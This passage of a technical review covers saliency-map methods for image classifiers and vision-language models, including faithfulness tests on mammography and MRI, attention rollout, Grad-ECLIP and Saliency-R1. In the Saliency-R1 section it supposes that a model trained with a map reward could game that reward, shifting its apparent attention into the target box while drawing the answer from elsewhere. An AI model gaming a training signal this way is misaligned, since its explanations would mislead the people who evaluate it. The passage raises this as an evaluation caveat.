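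The most useful control measures the classifier's reliance on the lesion without using the map. It fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and records how far the logit falls. Jaheen also filled in a 5-mm margin around the lesion, then subtracted the average effect of filling in up to five patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. For example, if the logit fell by 1.2 for the lesion and by 0.3 for the other patches, the reliance would be 0.9. Measured reliance was 0.34 lower in dense breasts, or 0.24 lower after adjustment. Because the classifiers relied less on lesions in dense breasts, a map that was fainter on those lesions may have been partly correct.

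Jaheen also ran ROAD on each map, removing between 1% and 20% of the breast. The symmetric relevance gain was above zero in 94% to 99% of the views, so the maps' pixel rankings were nearly always better than the same rankings reversed. Yet Grad-CAM's peak missed more than half of the cancers in dense breasts. Both results are possible because a map can have a positive gain even if its peak is far from the lesion, provided its brightest areas include some tissue that the classifier used and its darkest areas are plain fat.

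The adjusted difference in this gain between dense and other breasts was not significant for any method, so there is little evidence that the maps themselves become less faithful in dense breasts. The drop in reliance suggests that the cause lies in the classifiers instead. But these comparisons use group averages, so they can't show which explanation applies to a particular scan. They also come from one collection of old films and mostly from one training run per classifier. When Jaheen trained the networks twice more for Grad-CAM, the adjusted difference for that method varied as much between runs as between architectures.

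### Choosing what replaces a removed patch

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a breast MRI study by Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, shows how much a removal test can depend on what replaces the removed pixels. They trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and passes information between them, to classify scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". The dataset had 1,022 scans of single breasts, including 116 for testing. Accuracy was 57%, but the network was better at recognizing malignant cases than the other two classes.

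They ran the deletion test with four replacements: black, white, the darkest value in the scan, and an attention mask, which makes the network leave a patch out of its calculations. Lower scores are better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
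| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, even the best map barely beat a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The black and white values lay far outside the range of any test scan, so a few of these patches may have disrupted the prediction wherever they were placed. With the attention mask, all three methods clearly beat the random order. Poolpol and colleagues consider masking attention the most principled way to remove a patch, but an ordinary convolutional network has no attention to mask.

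Which of the two leading methods did better depended on what replaced the removed patches, though their scores were too close to rank with confidence. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention with gradients, did slightly better with black patches, and Grad-CAM did slightly better with white patches or the darkest value. With the attention mask, they tied over the whole curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of removals. Those early removals matter more for a small lesion, because a good map should place it among the first few patches removed.

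Another pitfall was comparing maps for one class with maps that don't depend on the class, such as attention maps. With the attention mask, a map of the last layer's attention scored 0.407 on deletion, where lower is better, and Grad-CAM scored 0.336. Poolpol and colleagues then removed the Grad-CAM maps' dependence on the class by averaging them over all three classes, using absolute gradients. The result scored 0.475, worse than the attention map, so Grad-CAM's lead came largely from using a map specific to the class being explained.

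### When a map leaves a lesion dark

Suppose a classifier calls a scan of a dense breast malignant, but the Grad-CAM map does not highlight the visible mass. If the audit shows that the classifier relied on the mass, the map missed it. If filling in the mass barely lowers the classifier's score, the map may be right, and the more serious concern is that the classifier called the scan malignant without using the visible cancer. The score could also stay high because other parts of the scan provide the same evidence, so concluding that the classifier did not use the mass would require filling in both the mass and the regions the map highlights.

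It would be wise to repeat the measurement with a second kind of filling for the removed pixels. If the result changes, the filling probably caused some of the effect, and neither result is reliable on its own.

A failed randomization test should affect the choice of method more than a passed one. Guided Backpropagation may do well on tests that remove the pixels it highlights, but its maps can look much the same for a trained network and one with random weights, so they are a poor way to check what a classifier has learned about cancer. Grad-CAM has done better on these tests, but the audit's results are no reason to treat the peak of its map as the location of a tumor.

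These results don't cover cancers that dense tissue hides completely. Every scan in the audit contained a lesion that a radiologist had already found, so the audit didn't test what a map would highlight when nobody had seen the cancer.

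## Vision transformers and vision-language models shown several objects

A convolutional network roughly keeps a photograph's layout up to its last feature maps, so software can stretch a coarse CAM grid over the picture without large location errors. Vision transformers, the other main family of image classifiers, also work on a grid, but a position in that grid indicates less reliably where the information came from.

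### How patches exchange information

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, so a 224 × 224-pixel photograph gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds a class token that belongs to no patch. Every layer uses attention to update each token with information from all the tokens. The layer computes a query for the token being updated, and a key and a value for every token. It compares the query with each key and applies a softmax to the resulting scores, which gives attention weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to the token. Each layer has several heads, which do this calculation in parallel. After the last layer, the network computes the class scores from the class token alone.

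A patch token in a vision transformer can draw on any part of the picture from the first layer on, unlike a cell in a convolutional network. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) point out in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* that information from different tokens becomes increasingly mixed from layer to layer, which makes attention weights unreliable as explanations. If the token for a patch of grass has absorbed information about a cat, a map may highlight the grass because of the cat.

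In some large transformers, a few patch tokens store information about the whole picture. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied DINOv2, a network trained without labels. About 2% of its patch tokens had a norm, or overall size, roughly ten times that of the others, and these outliers lay mostly in plain background. A simple classifier could identify an ordinary token's position 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. Identifying the type of aircraft in a photograph from one randomly chosen token was 17.1% accurate with ordinary tokens and 79.1% accurate with outliers. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, with 65.8% accuracy for ordinary tokens and 69.0% for outliers.

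Darcet and colleagues retrained networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any patch. This removed the outliers and made the attention maps smoother, but not necessarily more informative. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that the class token may then get its information mainly from the registers, which a map of the patches leaves out. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by editing the activity of the neurons that create the outliers, though the resulting map explains the edited network rather than the original.

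### Raw attention and rollout

The simplest transformer map shows how much attention the class token gives each patch in the last layer. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed, also follows the earlier layers. In the form given in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), it mixes each layer's attention matrix $A_l$ equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for what a token keeps of its own contents, and multiplies the layers together:

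$$\hat A_l = \tfrac12 A_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2\,\hat A_1$$

Suppose a network has two layers. In the first layer, the grass patch gives 80% of its attention to the cat patch and 20% to itself, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token gives 80% of its attention to the grass and 20% to the cat. A map of the second layer's raw attention makes the grass four times as bright as the cat. In rollout, the cat gets 0.1 directly and $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ through the grass, for a total of 0.26. The grass keeps $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$.

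Rollout corrects for some of the mixing, but it uses only the attention weights and leaves out the information the tokens pass on. As *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes, a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering to the class. Neither formula contains a class score, so a photograph of a cat and a dog gets the same map for either animal.

### Maps for one of two classes

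Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, brought the class into rollout by replacing the attention weights:

$$\bar A_l = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A_l \odot R_l)^+\big]$$

Here $\nabla A_l$ is the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to each attention weight, and $R_l$ is each weight's relevance, which a rule similar to LRP calculates by distributing the score backward through the network. The method multiplies the two entry by entry, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads $h$, and multiplies the layers' matrices together as in rollout. The map is the class token's row of the result.

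Grad-CAM also needs adapting. Only the class token affects the score after the last layer, so the gradient at every patch there is zero. Chefer and colleagues instead treated the class token's attention weights in the last layer as the feature maps, with one map per head:

$$\mathrm{GradCAM}^c_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha^c_h A^h_{\text{cls},i}\Big)$$

where $\alpha^c_h$ is the average gradient for head $h$. They tested the methods on ImageNet by removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measuring accuracy. They also compared the maps with outlines of the objects.

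| Method | Depends on the class | Accuracy, brightest pixels removed first (lower is better) | Accuracy, faintest removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | No | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37% |
| Rollout | No | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42% |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82% |
| Chefer and colleagues | Yes | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95% |

Rollout came fairly close to the best method on ImageNet without using the class. This would be more surprising on pictures of a cat and a dog, but most ImageNet photographs have one main object. For two-class pictures, Chefer and colleagues give only examples, which don't measure how faithful the maps are. Their own maps moved from one object to the other when the class changed. Grad-CAM's did too, though the researchers found them unconvincing. The other methods gave similar maps for both classes.

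Using the gradient and relevance in the last layer alone gave 18.01 on the first test, only about one point worse than the full method, which follows the information through all the layers.

Grad-CAM's poor result also may not carry over to other tasks. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Grad-CAM had the highest insertion score on breast scans, 0.637, compared with 0.565 for rollout and 0.562 for last-layer attention. Researchers adapt Grad-CAM to transformers in different ways, some using patch tokens instead of attention weights, so two papers may be testing different methods under the same name.

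### Matching a picture with a phrase

CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, has no fixed list of classes. It turns an image into one vector and a piece of text into another, and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. A saliency map can therefore explain the score for any phrase, such as "the dog".

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, explain this score with a formula related to Grad-CAM's:

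$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here $v_{ic}$ is channel $c$ of patch $i$'s value in the last attention layer. The weight $w_c$ is the gradient of the matching score with respect to channel $c$ of the class token's attention output, and $\lambda_i$ measures how well the patch's key matches the class token's query. The phrase affects the map through $w_c$. Suppose a dog patch has the value (3, 0) with $\lambda = 0.5$, and a car patch has (0, 2) with $\lambda = 1$. If the weights are (1, −1) for "dog" and (−1, 1) for "car", the "dog" map is 1.5 at the dog patch and 0 at the car patch, and the "car" map is 0 at the dog patch and 2 at the car patch.

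The formula departs from CLIP's calculation in two ways. CLIP's softmax puts nearly all the attention on a few patches, so Zhao and colleagues replace it with the raw matches rescaled to between 0 and 1. This can brighten patches that contributed almost nothing to the class token. They also run the attention layer with one head instead of several. With the original heads, the maps included some of the object's surroundings, which CLIP may have used.

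Grad-ECLIP did well when tested on the classifier's behavior. Its deletion score on ImageNet (lower is better) was 0.246, compared with 0.342 for Grad-CAM, 0.383 for raw attention and 0.408 for rollout. The peak of its map was on the object in 89% of photographs, compared with 18% for Grad-CAM, 14% for rollout and 12% for raw attention. Raw attention's 12% would make sense if CLIP stores information in background patches, as Darcet and colleagues found in OpenCLIP, an open version of the model.

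Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people which of two captions CLIP would score higher for a picture. They were right 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% with them. The questions with maps always came second, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

### One object among several of a kind

Naming the object works well when the objects are of different kinds. Grad-ECLIP's maps for "dog" and "car" in the same street scene highlight different regions. Naming a color can also single out one of several objects. In one photograph, the map for "toy" covers all three toys, and adding a color narrows it to the right one.

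Other descriptions help much less. Zhao and colleagues compared maps with the correct objects in 50 computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The average similarity, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.67 for color words, 0.60 for shape, 0.58 for material, 0.46 for size and 0.28 for position. Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change how well the map matched the sphere on the left. Asking for "the left dog" therefore does little to single out one of two dogs.

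This seems to be because CLIP handles a phrase largely one word at a time. Across 60 photographs, the map for a phrase was almost identical to the sum of the maps for its words. The similarity was 0.975 when the adjective and noun together fit the picture and 0.948 when they didn't. In a photograph with no white horse, the map for "white horse" highlighted a horse of another color. If the maps add up this way, the "white horse" map for a picture of a brown horse beside a white dog should highlight both animals.

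The map may be right about this, since adding a wrong adjective to the noun changed CLIP's matching score only slightly. The evidence on "left" comes only from maps. One could check it by mirroring the picture and seeing whether the scores for "left sphere" and "right sphere" change.

### Maps for a generated answer

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in words, generating one text token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Each text token has its own logit, so each can have its own map. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, calculate how much each image patch adds directly to that logit:

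$$c_p = \sum_{l,h} \alpha^{l,h}_p\; u^T W^{l,h} x^l_p$$

For layer $l$ and head $h$, $\alpha^{l,h}_p$ is the attention given to patch $p$, $x^l_p$ is the patch's token as it enters the layer, $W^{l,h}$ converts that token into the head's output, and $u$ converts that output into the logit. The method keeps the positive contributions and sums the maps for all the text tokens in the answer.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Gong and colleagues trace information from the picture through this text by multiplying two sets of attention weights. If the weight from a word of the answer to a word of the reasoning is 0.5, and the weight from that reasoning word to an image patch showing a dog is 0.4, the patch gets a weight of 0.2.

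The calculation is fast because it needs no extra run of the model, but it counts only direct contributions. It also credits a patch with everything its token contains by that layer, including information from other parts of the picture. Because softmax is applied to the logits, a vector shared by every word could change the maps without changing the answer, as with the two classifiers that agreed on every image.

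In a deletion test on captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing the 5% of pixels that the method ranked highest left the captions' normalized log-likelihood at 71.0, compared with 76.4 for the next best method and about 84 to 85 for raw attention and rollout. In the insertion test, another method, TAM, did better with 15% of the pixels inserted, scoring 23.5 against 14.4.

Gong and colleagues then used the maps in training. They collected 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the picture needed to answer it. The model received one reward for a correct answer, another for the right format, and a third equal to the share of its map inside the box. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were as follows.

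| Model | Peak inside the box | Share of map inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.49% | 19.26% |
| Trained without the map reward | 32.58% | 25.32% |
| Trained with the map reward | 38.63% | 30.08% |

More than half of the improvement in each column came without the map reward, and the peak still missed the box in over 60% of cases. These scores also measure nearly the same thing as the reward. A model could learn to move its direct contributions into the box while still getting the answer from outside it through indirect contributions. Gong and colleagues ran their deletion tests on the original 3B model, so those tests don't rule this out for the trained model.

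The effect on accuracy is better evidence that the reward changed how the model uses pictures. Average accuracy across nine benchmarks was 1.5 points higher with the map reward than without it, and a version trained on the map reward alone came within 0.6 points of the full method. But the score on MMBench, a general benchmark, fell to 81.8 from the untrained model's 82.8. Gong and colleagues note that their boxes are coarse and their models fairly small.

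*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) scores each step of the reasoning separately. Another model finds the objects mentioned in the step, and the score is the average attention in those regions divided by the highest attention anywhere in the picture. If a step mentions two dogs of equal size, and attention is at its maximum across one and zero across the other, the score is 0.5, whereas a pointing game would count this as a complete success. But a single background patch with extreme attention could lower the score even if both dogs received equal attention.

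### Searching for regions that support an answer

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search for a small part of the picture that supports the answer by itself, without using attention or gradients. They divide the picture into 64 regions and score a set of regions by the probability of the target answer when everything else is hidden. Greedy search, an existing method, adds one region at a time, always the one that helps most. It can miss two regions that help only in combination, such as those showing two objects that are both needed for the answer.

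Their method, TRACE, looks for a set of eight regions for classification and ten for questions. In each of five rounds, it tries 32 random sets, keeps the best seven, and makes their regions more likely to be drawn again. This takes at most 160 runs, although there are about 4.4 billion possible sets of eight.

Starting greedy search from the TRACE set raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 on photographs that a version of CLIP had classified correctly. For a ResNet-101, the score rose only from 0.841 to 0.848, and the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. TRACE searches for regions that are enough to produce the model's answer, which is close to what insertion measures, so that test favors it.

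Gu and colleagues also applied TRACE to wrong answers about whether an object is in a picture, such as "yes" for something absent. When the model saw only the ten chosen regions, its answer became correct in 255 of 270 cases (94.4%) for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 (96.0%) for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. With IGOS++, a later version of I-GOS, the figures were 72.6% and 70.3%.

These repairs don't establish that the ten regions explain the mistake. Hiding most of a picture might be enough to turn "yes" into "no", and testing random masks would show how often that happens. The search also targets the corrected answer, so someone has to know that answer beforehand.

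The fixed size of the set is another limit, because the regions TRACE picks for a small set can differ from the top regions of a larger one. On average across 100 photographs, only 43% of the regions it picked when limited to four were also among the top four of its eight-region set.

### When the named object is absent

A map for a phrase can be bright even if nothing in the picture matches the phrase. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) prompted two models to point to every place they would check for a target, such as a bottle. In scenes without the target, the points from one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, had a correlation of 0.45 with where people looked during the same search and 0.19 with where people looked when they viewed the scene freely. In its written reasoning about one scene, the model listed places to look near the table, under it and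 behind the dishes.

These maps consist of locations the models output when prompted, so they aren't attributions. But maps built from the models' attention weights showed the same pattern more weakly. A table could therefore be bright on an attention map for "bottle" simply because it is a likely place for a bottle.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested whether matching words to regions can reveal that something is missing. It gave three object detectors 452 pairs of pictures, one original and one with an essential part of an object edited out, along with the name of the part. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.64 at telling the two versions apart. The detectors produce boxes instead of saliency maps, but the difficulty is the same because the rest of the object still fits the name of the part.

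However, some evidence suggests that a model may contain information that an object is absent. In the photograph with no white horse, Grad-ECLIP's map for the word "white" alone stayed dark. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) found neurons that respond particularly to words with no counterpart in the picture, and used them to train a detector for such words. A heat map has no location where it can show that an object is absent. The map for "bottle" is easier to interpret alongside the model's score for "bottle" and its score for the same scene with a bottle added.
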